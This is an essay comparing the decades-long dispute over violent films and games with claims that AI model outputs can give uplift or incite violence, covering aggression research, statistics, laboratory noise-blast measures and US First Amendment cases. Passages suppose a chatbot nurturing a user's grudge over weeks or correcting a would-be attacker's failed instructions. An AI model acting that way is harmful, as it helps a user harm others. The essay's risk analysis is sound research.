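# What the violent media controversy implies for estimating harm from AI model outputs

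## The dispute over violent media and the claims now made about AI

The violent media controversy is a dispute, mostly among psychologists, over whether violent films, television programmes and video games make people more aggressive. It developed around television in the 1950s, later extended to video games, and remains unresolved. People now make similar claims that the outputs of AI models, such as those behind chatbots, can help someone do something dangerous or move someone to violence. Researchers on violent media have argued for decades about how to establish whether exposure caused harm, and anyone who studies harm from AI models will face most of the same difficulties.

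Much of the dispute stems from the difference between aggression and violence. *Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) defines aggression as behaviour directed at another person with the immediate intent to cause harm, where the target wants to avoid that harm. Violence is aggression that causes or aims at serious physical injury. In the paper's example, a child who pushes another child off a tricycle is aggressive but not violent. Most aggression is not violent, so evidence about aggression is not necessarily evidence about violence.

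### From the Bobo doll to video games

The US Congress held hearings on television and juvenile delinquency as early as 1952. A British team reported finding no relationship between television violence and aggression in 1958, but an American team reported finding one in 1961.

The experiment that people remember also dates from 1961, and it did not involve television. In *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) grouped 72 nursery-school children, aged about three to five, by how aggressive they already were, then randomly assigned them to watch an aggressive adult, a quiet adult or no adult. Each child in the first two groups made pictures with potato prints while the adult played across the room. The quiet adult assembled construction toys. The aggressive adult turned after a minute to a five-foot inflatable "Bobo" doll, sat on it,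 punched its nose, hit it with a mallet, and threw and kicked it about the room. The experimenter then took every child to a room of attractive toys, withdrew the toys to cause mild frustration, and let the child play elsewhere for 20 minutes with a smaller doll, a mallet, dart guns and gentler toys.

Children who had seen an adult attack the doll copied the adult's unusual acts and phrases, which the other children hardly ever produced. But the three groups did not differ in how often they punched the doll or in aggressive play with the guns. They did differ in hostile acts that the adult had not demonstrated, and the main difference was between children who saw the aggressive adult and those who saw the quiet one. These results are good evidence that children learn the form of an aggressive act by watching it, but much weaker evidence that watching makes them want to hurt anybody, especially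 since the target was a doll rather than a person who wants to avoid harm.

Bandura then argued that children imitate the behaviour they see around them, including on television, and for a time officials largely agreed. *Violence in Mass Media* (Aliprandini and Finley, 2024) recounts that an advisory committee to the US surgeon general concluded in 1972 that televised violence harmed children's development, and that a 1996 law required television sets above a certain size to carry a chip that let parents block programmes. After two students murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999, critics partly blamed the pair's violent games and films. Commentators assumed that violent media had also contributed to the Virginia Tech murders of 2007, but *Violent Video Games, Catharsis Seeking, Bullying, and Delinquency* (Ferguson, Olson and colleagues, 2010) notes that the official investigation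 found no evidence that the killer had ever played a violent video game. By then, US states had passed at least ten laws to keep such games from young people, and courts had blocked or overturned all of them. The American Psychological Association meanwhile linked violent games to aggression in statements that many scholars disputed.

### Two camps and two theories

Craig Anderson, Brad Bushman and their colleagues hold that violent media cause aggression. Anderson and colleagues (2003) made the fullest case for this in *Influence of Media Violence on Youth*. They concluded that brief exposure raises the likelihood of aggressive behaviour, thoughts and emotions, and that studies following children for years link heavy exposure to later aggression, including physical assaults and spouse abuse. They found the evidence consistent across methods, samples and media, and clearest for television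 and film. The position is strong because it combines experiments, which can isolate a cause but only in mild behaviour, with studies of ordinary life, which cover serious behaviour but have more trouble isolating the cause.

Anderson and Bushman's theory, the general aggression model, holds that features of the person (traits, beliefs, habits of interpretation) and of the situation (an insult, a weapon in view, a violent film) act together on the person's thoughts, feelings and bodily arousal. These influence a quick judgement of what is going on, which leads to an act, sometimes after second thoughts. A person bumped in a crowd, for example, takes it for an attack if they have been having aggressive thoughts, but for an accident if they have been thinking about the crowd. In this model, violent media have two effects. They make aggressive ideas easier to call to mind for a short while,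 which is called priming. They also teach "scripts", ready-made plans of action that come to mind more and more easily, as when a child has watched thousands of televised disputes end in gunfire. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, suspected that most effects in short experiments come from priming, in which case those experiments provide little evidence about the lasting change that worries parents.

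The sceptics include Christopher Ferguson, Andrew Przybylski and Malte Elson. The main objections from Ferguson and colleagues are that laboratory measures of aggression correlate poorly with real aggressive acts, that other factors such as sex and family violence may explain the associations, that journals prefer positive results, and that the effects are small in any case. *New Evidence Suggests Media Violence Effects May Be Minimal*, which Ferguson wrote for clinicians in Psychiatric Times, argues that effects are "user driven rather than content driven". He says people choose media to suit their moods and goals, so the same violent game may frustrate one player and relax another. Perhaps the best single piece of evidence on this side is Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*. They preregistered their analysis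 (put it on public record before they saw the data), used official ratings to measure the violence of each game, and asked carers, not the teenagers, about aggressive behaviour. They found no association between playing violent games and aggressive behaviour.

The sceptics' rival theory is the catalyst model, which Ferguson and colleagues proposed in 2008. It holds that a disposition to violence comes from genes and early social life, especially family and peers, and that stress then triggers particular acts. People with a stronger disposition need less stress to act violently. In this model, media violence is at most a weak cause, though it can supply the style of a crime, such as a method or a costume, to someone whose motive comes from elsewhere. When Texas A&M International University (2008) announced the research, it described the issue as whether games directly cause aggression or whether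 the link is a by-product of family violence and an innate motivation to violence. *Paradigm Change in Aggression Research* (Ferguson and Dyck, 2012) called for retiring the general aggression model.

Support for the catalyst model is limited, and much of it comes from offenders. The criminologist Ray Surette surveyed 574 prison inmates about copying crimes and found that those who saw the media as a useful source of criminal know-how were more likely to be copycats. The Forensic Panel's *Cause or Catalyst*, a commentary on this work, describes violent media as a "rudder" for people already motivated to offend rather than a trigger. But everyone in Surette's sample was already an offender, so the survey could not show whether media help turn people into offenders. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *When severe violence becomes a script*, applies a similar idea to killings by mothers with psychosis,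 which are rare, and cautions that a crime's resemblance to a publicized one is weak evidence that the publicity influenced it.

The theories make different predictions, observable in principle, about what would happen if violent media vanished. The general aggression model predicts less aggression, while the catalyst model predicts about as much violence as before, in different forms.

### The statistics behind the argument

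A randomized experiment assigns people to treatments by chance, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. In the Bobo doll experiment, the 24 children who saw an aggressive adult later hit objects other than the doll with a mallet 20.0 times on average, compared with 13.3 times for the 24 who saw no adult. The first average is about 50% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups were so small, and the children varied so much, that luck could easily have produced it.

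A cross-sectional study measures people only once, so other differences between them can look like effects of violent media. In a hypothetical group of 500 boys and 500 girls, 400 of the boys and 100 of the girls play violent games, and 10% of the boys and 2% of the girls get into fights whether they play or not. Among the 500 players, 42 fight (8.4%), compared with 18 of the 500 non-players (3.6%). Players fight more than twice as often as non-players, even though the games have no effect on fighting.

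A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, which helps show whether exposure or aggression came first. Scientific American's *Do Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression?* describes one by the psychologist Jay Hull and colleagues, which began with children who had not been sent to the principal's office for fighting in the previous month. Over the next eight months, 4.8% of those who rarely played violent games and 9% of frequent players were sent there. The risk ratio, one rate divided by the other, is about 1.9, and the difference is about four children in a hundred. Because the exposure came first, it is harder to argue that fighting led children to the games, though a violent home could still have caused both. *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression* (2025), which covers violent media more broadly and surveyed Chinese pupils three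 times, reports that early exposure predicted later aggression but early aggression did not predict later exposure.

The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Its square gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other. Hull's team later pooled 24 studies and found a correlation of about 0.08, which squares to 0.0064, or less than 1% of the variation in aggression. Ferguson called this essentially meaningless. Hull replied with the principal's-office figures, which came from a study with nearly the same effect size, 0.083. Both men's arithmetic was correct, since a small r and a near-doubling of risk can describe the same children. The range that Anderson and colleagues called substantial, .13 to .32, corresponds to roughly 2% to 10% of the variation.

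Pooling of this kind is called meta-analysis. In its simplest form, larger studies get more weight. If r is .05 in a study of 900 people and .25 in a study of 100, the weighted average is .07, whereas the unweighted average is .15. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth...*, pooled 28 longitudinal samples with some 21,000 young people and obtained r = .059, with a 95% confidence interval from .034 to .084. Such an interval is a range of values compatible with the data, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated uses if its assumptions hold. This one excludes zero, so the association is probably not due to chance. It also lies entirely below .10, the threshold under which the team had decided in advance to treat an effect as practically unimportant. For the studies with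 the best methods, the estimate fell to .012, and the interval, −.010 to .034, included zero.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Przybylski and Weinstein calculated that 443 people would give them a 99% chance of detecting r = .20, close to what earlier surveys had suggested, and they recruited 1,004. Their null result is therefore strong evidence against an effect that large, but weak evidence against an effect of .06, the size that Drummond and colleagues found. A sample of 1,004 has, by a standard calculation, slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of .06, and a 99% chance would require about 5,000 people.

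### Uplift, incitement and the chain to harm

One claim about AI concerns ability. Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance of a task that comes from having an AI model, compared with the same person or a similar one without it. The worry is that a model might let someone make a weapon, or break into a computer network, who could not otherwise have done so. The other claim concerns willingness. A model might incite: its outputs might make a person readier to commit violence, for instance by agreeing over weeks of conversation that an enemy deserves to suffer. (Lawyers use "incitement" more narrowly, for speech that the law may punish.)

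Either way, harm requires every step in a sequence: a model produces an output, the output changes its user, the user attempts an attack, the attempt succeeds, and the success does harm. Uplift does no harm of this kind if the user never wants to attack, but incitement can lead to harm without any technical help, because stabbing someone takes little expertise. The two can also reinforce each other. Anderson and Bushman report that people are much more likely to choose an aggressive act if they believe they can carry it out and that it will work. A model that made an attack look feasible might therefore make it more tempting.

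Researchers on violent media have studied the early part of this chain most closely. Experimenters measure thoughts and feelings soon after exposure, and then a mild substitute for an attack, such as a blast of noise that the participant sends to an opponent, because they cannot ethically provoke young people into real violence. Ferguson, writing for the British Psychological Society, says, in a borrowed phrase, that researchers answer "Big V" questions about violence in society with "little v" data from the laboratory. Surveys cover later steps, including fights, bullying and delinquency. Studies of crime rates relate the popularity of a medium directly to harm, without observing the steps in between. Researchers have rarely examined whether an attempt at violence succeeds, because acts such as shoving someone require no instructions.

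Claims about uplift mainly concern whether an attempt to cause harm succeeds. Trials compare how well people perform a task with and without a model, usually using a safer task as a proxy for the dangerous one. The participants are volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone, so these trials don't measure whether people would attempt the harm. In research on incitement, experiments can record a change in someone's beliefs or attitudes, and investigators can trace an attack back to the attacker's conversations, but the step from changed attitude to attempt is as hard to observe as it was for television.

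The older dispute's lessons about measurement probably also apply to AI models, since a noise blast is a poor substitute for murder whether the suspected cause is a film or a chatbot. Other conclusions depend on the nature of films and games, and three properties of model outputs put those in doubt. Outputs are interactive, so a user can object, ask again and get a different answer. They can be personalized, shaped by information about the user or by the conversation so far. This blurs Ferguson's contrast between effects that users drive and effects that content drives, because the user's aims now help to produce the content. Outputs can also be actionable, meaning specific, correct and complete enough for the reader to act on. This makes even the catalyst model, the more reassuring of the two theories when applied to films, less reassuring when applied to AI. If media affect only the form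 of violence, a film may change what a killer wears, but instructions that work may change the weapon, and with it the number of people who die.

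## Depicting violence, encouraging it and giving instructions

A chatbot can depict violence, as when it writes a story about a murder. It can encourage violence, as when it tells a user that a former boss deserves to suffer. It can also give instructions for committing violence. If depiction and encouragement lead to violence, they do so by changing what someone wants to do, whereas instructions change what someone is able to do. Research on violent films and games is almost entirely about depiction, so its relevance to AI depends on which of these a model is doing.

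The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), lists what a person generally needs to commit a crime: the desire, the knowledge and ability, and either a belief that the risk of arrest is low enough or a willingness to ignore that risk. Speech that praises crime can supply the desire, while information can supply the knowledge and reduce the risk. Volokh groups films that inspire copycat crimes with speech that advocates crime, because the danger in both cases is that they will make some people want to commit one.

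Volokh argues that information may well be more dangerous than advocacy. Advocacy usually has to work slowly on someone who could commit a crime undetected but doesn't want to, and who also hears a steady supply of messages in favour of obeying the law. Information can immediately equip someone who would gladly commit the crime but doesn't know how, and no counterargument can take it back. How much this matters in practice depends on how many people are willing but lack the knowledge, which Volokh does not estimate. The categories also overlap a little, since advice on escaping detection is information but may make a hesitant person willing.

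### What makes an output actionable

Most statements about how people commit violence don't help someone commit it. An output is actionable only if it is specific, correct, complete and suited to the reader's means. "Bread is made by mixing flour, water and yeast, letting the dough rise and baking it" is correct but not specific. A recipe with exact quantities and the wrong oven temperature is specific but incorrect. A recipe that never explains how to tell when the dough has risen is incomplete for a beginner, though not for a baker, and even a perfect recipe doesn't help someone without an oven. Actionability therefore depends on both the text and the reader, so the same page can be actionable for a trained engineer and useless to a teenager.

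These qualities do not simply add up, because instructions that get nine steps out of ten right may still fail completely. Correcting the one wrong step can therefore matter more than the other nine. The reader also has to trust the instructions. As Volokh points out, a would-be bomber wants a manual that will not get him killed while he builds the bomb, and doubts about reliability may lead some criminals to attempt something less dangerous.

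Counterfactual availability is how easily the user could have obtained the same help without the model. It determines the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds. Suppose 100 people who want to carry out the same attack all consult a chatbot, and 13 succeed. If 10 would have succeeded with only books and websites, the chatbot added three successes. Those three are still serious, but counting all 13 would overstate the chatbot's contribution by a factor of more than four.

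A thriller can be harder to classify than a recipe, because a writer who researches a method carefully may print something specific and correct. Volokh counts such novels as crime-facilitating speech, which he defines as communication that, intentionally or not, conveys information that makes a crime easier or safer to commit or get away with. But a plot seldom needs every step, and a novelist doesn't know the reader's skills or equipment, so the novel is mostly depiction with a little instruction. Anyone could also buy the novel, so a chatbot that summarizes its plot adds almost nothing.

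A demolition manual in a library is clearly instruction. It may be specific, correct and complete, but only for readers with the training and materials its writers assumed. Volokh calls such material dual-use because engineers need it, criminals can misuse it, and the distributor often cannot tell the two groups apart. If a chatbot repeats a page of the manual to someone who could easily have borrowed it, the output is dangerous in the same way as the book but adds little risk, apart from saving the user time and perhaps the need to ask a librarian.

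Suppose the user has borrowed the manual, tried to follow it and failed. The user describes what went wrong, and the chatbot identifies the mistake. Its reply might be a single sentence that would look harmless without the rest of the conversation. Yet it corrects the instructions and adapts them to this user's means, which the manual could not do. Unlike the manual, the correction may not have been available without the model. The nearest substitute is a knowledgeable person, who might refuse to help, ask what the project is for or call the police. To judge whether outputs like this are actionable, an evaluator has to read the whole conversation and whatever instructions the user already had.

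Finally, a user may ask for a story in which a character explains a dangerous procedure to an apprentice. The output is instruction if the explanation would still work without the characters and plot, and depiction if nothing usable would remain, however gruesome the story. How shocking a text is, then, is a poor guide to how actionable it is, and a dry, polite answer to a technical question can be much more dangerous than a horror story about a massacre.

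### Where US courts drew the lines

American judges have decided cases about encouraging violence, giving instructions for it and depicting it, and they required different evidence for each. All of these cases involved the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech.

The leading case on encouragement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to film a rally where 12 hooded figures, some of them armed, burned a cross. He said in a speech that "there might have to be some revengeance taken" if the government continued to suppress white people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and struck down the law. It held that a state may punish advocacy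 of violence only if the advocacy is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. It also distinguished the abstract teaching that violence is morally justified from preparing a group for violent action.

This is the narrow legal meaning of incitement, and the National Constitution Center describes the decision as still good law. A prosecutor has to show what the speaker intended and what was about to happen on a particular occasion. A study showing that such speeches raise the average listener's hostility would not be enough. Proof that a chatbot had spent weeks nurturing a user's grudge would probably not be enough either, because nothing lawless would have been imminent for most of that time. Justice Douglas's concurring opinion quotes Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's earlier statement that "every idea is an incitement". If so, a rule against everything that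 makes violence more attractive would cover a great deal of political speech. The legal test is narrow in order to protect speech, and an output that does not meet the legal definition of incitement may still do harm.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether the First Amendment protects instructions for murder. James Perry ordered a manual for contract killers from the publisher Paladin in 1992. The following year he murdered a woman, her son and a third person in a plot with the woman's former husband. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders, but a lower court dismissed the suit on the ground that the First Amendment protected the book. The Fourth Circuit sent the case to trial, holding that the protection of abstract advocacy does not extend to teaching the techniques of murder, at least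 when the publisher intends to assist the crime.

For this stage of the case, Paladin had agreed that it intended criminals to use the book and that the book had assisted Perry. The court thought a jury could have reached both conclusions without that agreement. Perry owned the manual, and his methods matched it in too many details to dismiss as coincidence. The jury could infer Paladin's intent from the book's declared purpose, its promotion of murder, its marketing and its lack of any plausible lawful use. The court added that films and news reports would almost never meet this standard, even when someone copied a crime from them, because their makers have some other purpose.

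All this is good evidence that Perry used the book, but much weaker evidence that he needed it. The court did not ask whether, without it, he would still have committed the murders or would have been more likely to fail. No jury considered that question because, as Volokh recounts, Paladin settled, paid the families millions of dollars and stopped selling the manual. Copies then circulated free on the web.

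The Fourth Circuit observed that, besides giving instructions, the manual's author addressed the reader directly, praised the profession and answered doubts a beginner might have. The court described the instructions as so detailed that "it is as if the instructor were literally present". This presence is an illusion in a book, since Perry could not ask the author questions the way a user can ask a chatbot.

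Congress and Volokh both treat teaching someone who is known to have criminal aims as a special case. Volokh's *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech* quotes a federal statute that makes it a crime to teach anyone to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use the teaching for a violent federal crime. His longer article proposes that the Constitution should protect crime-facilitating speech with three exceptions: speech to one person or a few people whom the speaker knows to be likely to use it criminally, speech with almost no lawful value, and speech that could cause extraordinary harm, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague. A chatbot that corrects the errors of a user who has announced a criminal plan closely resembles the human adviser in the first exception, but it is unclear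 whose knowledge should count when the adviser is a program.

The leading decision on depiction is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. Seven of the nine justices voted to strike the law down, and Justice Scalia wrote for five of them. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, California had to show that it was necessary to serve a compelling interest, and any uncertainty in the evidence counted against the state. Scalia wrote that the studies, chiefly by Craig Anderson and a few other psychologists, "do not prove that violent video games cause minors to act aggressively". Most reported correlations, and the effects were tiny, such as children making louder noises in the minutes after playing. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more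 likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson had testified that the effects were about as large as those of television, and that researchers had found the same effects with Bugs Bunny cartoons and a picture of a gun. California restricted none of these, which made its stated concern about games hard to believe.

Scalia's criticism conflates two weaknesses. Surveys may identify the wrong cause, and experiments that record noise or word completion may measure the wrong outcome. More experiments of the same kind would help with the first problem but not the second.

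Justice Breyer, who dissented, consulted much of the same research and would have upheld the law. He cited experiments, surveys, studies that followed children over time and meta-analyses, along with statements by associations of paediatricians and psychologists. He listed the articles on both sides in two appendices and admitted that he lacked the expertise "to say definitively who is right". He and Scalia disagreed less about the data than about what judges should do when the evidence is uncertain. Breyer thought that they should defer to a legislature that had substantial expert support and had imposed only a modest restriction, since parents could still buy the games. Scalia thought that a state which restricts speech must prove its case. The majority found that California had not proved harm, but allowed that violent games might present a problem.

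### The argument from past panics

Scalia placed California's law in a long series. In the nineteenth century people blamed cheap crime novels for juvenile delinquency, and later they blamed films, radio dramas, comic books, television and song lyrics. It is natural to add chatbots to the list. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have repeatedly feared that a new medium would cause violence.
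2. Violent media turned out to be nearly harmless.
3. The outputs of AI models are relevantly like violent media.
4. Worries about the outputs are therefore probably another panic.

The history is accurate, and past false alarms are a good reason to be sceptical of a new alarm, provided it resembles them.

The claim that violent media are nearly harmless is plausible, but it goes further than the evidence. The long-term studies that Drummond and colleagues pooled support it, but Anderson's camp still disputes the conclusion. *Brown* does not settle the question, for the reason just given. Someone who accepts the sceptics' reading of the research can still assume that violent media are nearly harmless and ask what follows.

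Applying research on violent media to AI models assumes that model outputs are relevantly like violent media, which is largely true of depictions of violence. A violent story from a chatbot is much like one from a novelist, and if decades of research found little effect from violent films and games, it would be surprising if the same kind of story became dangerous because a model wrote it. The main reservation is that users can take part in the story and steer it. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar argument about games in 2011. Justice Scalia replied that readers had been able to choose the course of the plot in some books since at least 1969 and that all good literature is interactive. Justice Alito agreed that the law at issue was invalid, but because he thought it too vague rather than unsupported. He warned against assuming that a new technology is basically the same as an old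 one, and doubted that reading about an axe murder is much like swinging the axe in a realistic simulation. Alito was right that the experiences differ, but he had no evidence that the difference increases violence, and research on games, which were already interactive, gives that idea only limited support.

The argument has less force for encouragement. A game that rewards a player for killing imaginary soldiers does not usually urge the player to attack a real person, so research on games is weak evidence about the effect of urging. Advocacy of violence is far older than chatbots, and most people who hear it do nothing violent. Volokh thought such advocacy relatively weak partly because people also hear so much opposition to violence. But a lonely user in a long private conversation with a chatbot may hear less opposition, as plaintiffs in some current suits against AI companies allege.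 Experiments on persuasion by chatbots are better evidence on this point than any research on television.

Researchers on violent media asked whether players and viewers became more aggressive, not whether they became more competent at violence, so the argument from their findings doesn't extend to instructions. Even if violent films and games had no effect on anyone's willingness to commit violence, accurate instructions could still help an already willing attacker succeed in an attack that would otherwise have failed.

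Someone who favours the argument could answer that earlier panics were partly about instruction too. In 1909 the New York Times reported that the police had regarded cheap novels as "the most dangerous of textbooks in the school for crime", and were now saying the same of moving pictures. Breyer likewise called video games excellent teaching tools and noted that the armed forces train with them. This is a fair point about the history, but the reassuring research did not test the effects of instruction. The studies on both sides, including those Breyer cited, measured aggression rather than skill. The closest thing to a test is Ray Surette's survey of prison inmates, which linked copycat crime to valuing the media for criminal know-how. This evidence is thin, but it does not support the view that instruction is harmless.

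### Instructions that were already available

A better reason to doubt that instructions from AI models matter is that people have long been able to find instructions in books and online. Volokh made much the same point about attempts to ban dangerous publications. He wrote that copies of bomb-making instructions will probably always be available somewhere, and that members of organized criminal or terrorist groups will get reliable instructions whatever the law may be. If a given user could get reliable instructions for a given task elsewhere, the model's marginal risk is close to zero, even when its output is actionable.

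But the fact that information is available somewhere removes the marginal risk only if this user would have found it, recognized it as reliable and managed to apply it. Volokh thought that restrictions could still discourage small-time offenders, who depend on public sources and cannot easily tell good instructions from bad. He also noted that some information, such as details of a new invention or the layout of a particular building, is known to so few people that others may not learn it if those people don't disclose it.

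In one example, he suggested that even if experts published plain-English descriptions of how computer viruses work, many unskilled hackers would be unable to use them, because they could not turn a description into working code. In 2005 it was reasonable to distinguish in this way between knowledge that was public and help that was not. AI models now routinely write code from plain-English descriptions, so unless a model refuses, lacking that skill no longer stops hackers from using the published descriptions.

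Actual crimes can show that people use published instructions. Volokh cites a US Justice Department report that lists many bombings connected to particular publications. Such a list cannot show how many of the bombers would have failed without the publications, and it leaves out everyone who read them and gave up.

A randomized trial of uplift would be a better test, provided that the people without a model had the internet, books and plenty of time. If they had nothing, the trial would attribute to the model what people could have learned from published sources. It would also help to include a third group whose model could find and quote published sources but not correct mistakes. If all three groups did equally well, the reply that the instructions were already available would be right for people and tasks of that kind. If the quoting model helped no more than ordinary search, but the full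 model helped much more, that would mean people could find the published instructions but couldn't use them well without having mistakes corrected.

The result would also depend on what else counts as available. Suppose two companies offer equally capable chatbots, and either would help a user whom no book or website could help. Each company can truthfully say that its own chatbot adds no risk, because the user would have gone to the other, yet the user would fail if both refused. Volokh describes a rule of American tort law that addresses a similar excuse by making each source of the same harmful information liable, even if others also supplied it. That rule assigns responsibility but doesn't measure risk. Anyone estimating marginal risk has to state whether they are comparing one model with a world that contains all the others, or all models with a world that has only books, websites and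 other people.

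## What laboratory measures of aggression measure

Most experiments on violent media and aggressive behaviour use the competitive reaction time task. Much of the case that violent media cause aggression depends on this test, because surveys have more trouble isolating a cause. The strength of that case therefore depends on the test's construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale, for example, has good construct validity for weight but poor validity for health, even though the two are related.

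### How the task works

The task descends from a 1967 procedure in which participants believed they were exchanging electric shocks with an opponent. Researchers later switched to noise, which is easier to use and raises fewer ethical problems. *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical version. The experimenter tells the participant that an opponent is playing on another computer. Before each round, the participant uses two sliders, each running from 0 to 10, to set the volume and length of a blast of noise, up to 100 decibels and five seconds. A rectangle then turns from yellow to red, and whoever clicks on it first wins. If the participant wins, the opponent supposedly hears that blast through headphones. A participant who loses hears a blast that the opponent supposedly chose.

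After 25 or 30 rounds, the researcher computes a score, such as the average volume the participant set, and treats a higher score as more aggression. In an experiment on video games, the researcher randomly assigns each participant to play a violent or a nonviolent game before the rounds begin, then compares the two groups' average scores.

The opponent doesn't exist, and a program fixes the wins, the losses and the opponent's blasts in advance. To help participants believe the opponent is real, Lobbestael and colleagues suggest leaving a jacket or bag in the hallway, or letting the participant overhear instructions to someone next door. Even so, they usually lose 3% to 10% of participants who don't believe it.

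Aggression requires an intention to harm, but the harm need not be serious. McCarthy and Elson (2018), in *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms*, accept that sending someone an unpleasant noise could qualify. But researchers observe the noise and have to infer the intention. A participant might want to deter the opponent from sending louder blasts, or to do what the experimenter seems to expect. Outside the laboratory, someone who is insulted can object or try to calm things down. Participants in the noise task can communicate with the opponent only by sending noise, so someone who merely wants to object may look aggressive. A more harmful act would make the intention clearer, but McCarthy and Elson suspect that even the mildest unmistakably aggressive act is about as harmful as researchers can allow in a laboratory.

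Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, found in one experiment that people who said they wanted to hurt the opponent also tended to say they wanted to impair the opponent's performance in order to win. The team could not separate aggression from competitiveness. The opponent's blast in the previous round also explained about a third of the variation in a participant's settings. A score therefore partly reflects the sequence of blasts that the researcher programmed, although retaliation can itself be aggressive.

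### Opposite conclusions from the same blasts

Even if every blast were aggressive, researchers would still have to turn dozens of settings into a score. Suppose two people play five rounds each, one after a violent game and one after a nonviolent game. The first sets the volume to 9, 1, 9, 1 and 1, while the second sets it to 5 every time. The average setting is 4.2 after the violent game and 5 after the nonviolent one, so the player of the nonviolent game looks more aggressive. But if the score is the number of loud blasts (settings from 8 to 10), the player of the violent game does, with two loud blasts to the other's none. Researchers have published results using both scores.

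Even the average depends on the units. On a common version of the scale, a setting of 1 is 50 decibels and each step adds 5. Perceived loudness roughly doubles with every 10 decibels, so a setting of 5 sounds about 4 times as loud as a setting of 1, and a setting of 9 sounds about 16 times as loud. Measured by perceived loudness, the same blasts average 7 after the violent game and 4 after the nonviolent one, which reverses the first conclusion.

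Elson and colleagues found something similar in real data when they applied 13 published scores to their own experiments. They compared p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below .05. In the largest experiment, 214 students played a violent or nonviolent version of a role-playing game. The p-values for the difference between the groups ranged from .07 to .93 depending on the score, so none of the differences was significant.

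In the second experiment, 84 people played a shooting game with either a grenade launcher and gory deaths or a toy gun that fired tennis balls. Two of the 13 scores differed significantly: average volume after losing a round (p = .045, just below the threshold) and the number of loud blasts (p < .001). But people who played the violent version also chose more very quiet blasts (volume 1 to 3), and the loud and quiet blasts largely cancelled out in the overall average. From the same data, a researcher could have reported that the violent version increased aggression, reduced it or had no effect.

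The third experiment compared 76 people who had won or lost a football video game. They could set only the length of the blasts, so only six scores applied, and winners and losers differed significantly on one of them. The three experiments show that a conclusion can depend on the choice of score, but they are too few to show how often this happens in published work.

Researchers have had many scores to choose from. Lobbestael and colleagues cite a later count by Elson, who found 157 scoring methods in 130 publications. Researchers had used most of them only once and had rarely explained their choice. Choosing a score after seeing the results can inflate the average published effect. Elson and colleagues describe a well-known experiment from 2000 in which Anderson and Dill calculated four scores and found a significant difference on only one, yet wrote of a "convergence of findings".

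### A defence and a repair

Defenders of the task reply that its flexibility is useful because researchers can use different scores to answer different questions. The first blast, for example, comes before the opponent has done anything, so it can measure unprovoked aggression, while later blasts can measure retaliation. Bushman and Baumeister gave this reason for using only the first round in a 1998 study. The defenders also see little evidence of misuse and recommend preregistration as a safeguard.

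This defence works well for a researcher who chooses a score to fit a question and says so beforehand, but less well for the literature as a whole, in which most papers do not explain their choice. The choice of score may also matter less for some questions than for others. Hyatt, Chester and colleagues (2019) found in *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms* that the task's relations with personality traits varied only slightly with the score. The effects of games in Elson's data varied much more.

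Lobbestael and colleagues tried to replace the many scores with a standard one. They pooled data from 423 people who had completed the 30-round version, including some patients from a forensic psychiatric clinic, and used factor analysis, which finds groups of measurements that tend to rise and fall together. The volume and length settings from the first seven rounds, which participants chose before hearing any noise from the opponent, formed one group, and those from the remaining 23 rounds formed another. The team therefore recommended one average for unprovoked aggression and another for provoked aggression.

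This is an improvement, because researchers who adopt it can no longer pick whichever score suits them. But the two groups accounted for only 41% of the variation. Models with more groups fitted the data better, and the team preferred two partly because the extra groups made no theoretical sense. In a separate sample of 180 people who had played the 25-round version, all the settings formed a single group. More fundamentally, factor analysis can show that settings vary together, but not that they measure aggression.

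### Whether the scores predict aggression elsewhere

A measure has predictive validity if it predicts the outcome it stands for. The most encouraging evidence for the task is that its scores correlate with other signs of aggressiveness. Among 337 of their participants, Lobbestael and colleagues found correlations of .11 to .26 between the two new scores and people's reports of their own aggression. The highest was between provoked blasts and a tendency to react aggressively, and it accounts for about 7% of the variation. Chester and Lasko (2019), in *Validating a Standardized Approach to the Taylor Aggression Paradigm*, preregistered two studies, with 177 and 167 participants. Scores rose when the researchers provoked people, and they correlated with other laboratory measures and with traits usually linked to aggression. Evidence that the scores reflected behaviour outside the laboratory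 was mixed.

Sceptics gave the task to 103 students and asked them about past violent crimes and violence towards partners. Neither volume nor length was related to these in the group as a whole. This counts against a strong relationship, but a sample of that size has only about an even chance of detecting a correlation of .20. The study also relied on what students were willing to admit. The task is probably weakly related to everyday aggressiveness, but nobody has shown that it predicts serious violence. *Future Directions in Aggression Research* (2026), a review, still lists the difficulty of applying laboratory results to real situations among the main problems of such tasks.

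Some researchers have nonetheless drawn conclusions about serious violence. Elson and colleagues describe an experiment by Bushman and others in which university students read a Bible passage where God sanctions violence and then did the noise task. Bushman's team suggested that religious extremists who concentrated on such passages might become more brutal. The students' noise blasts are very weak evidence for that claim, although it could be true.

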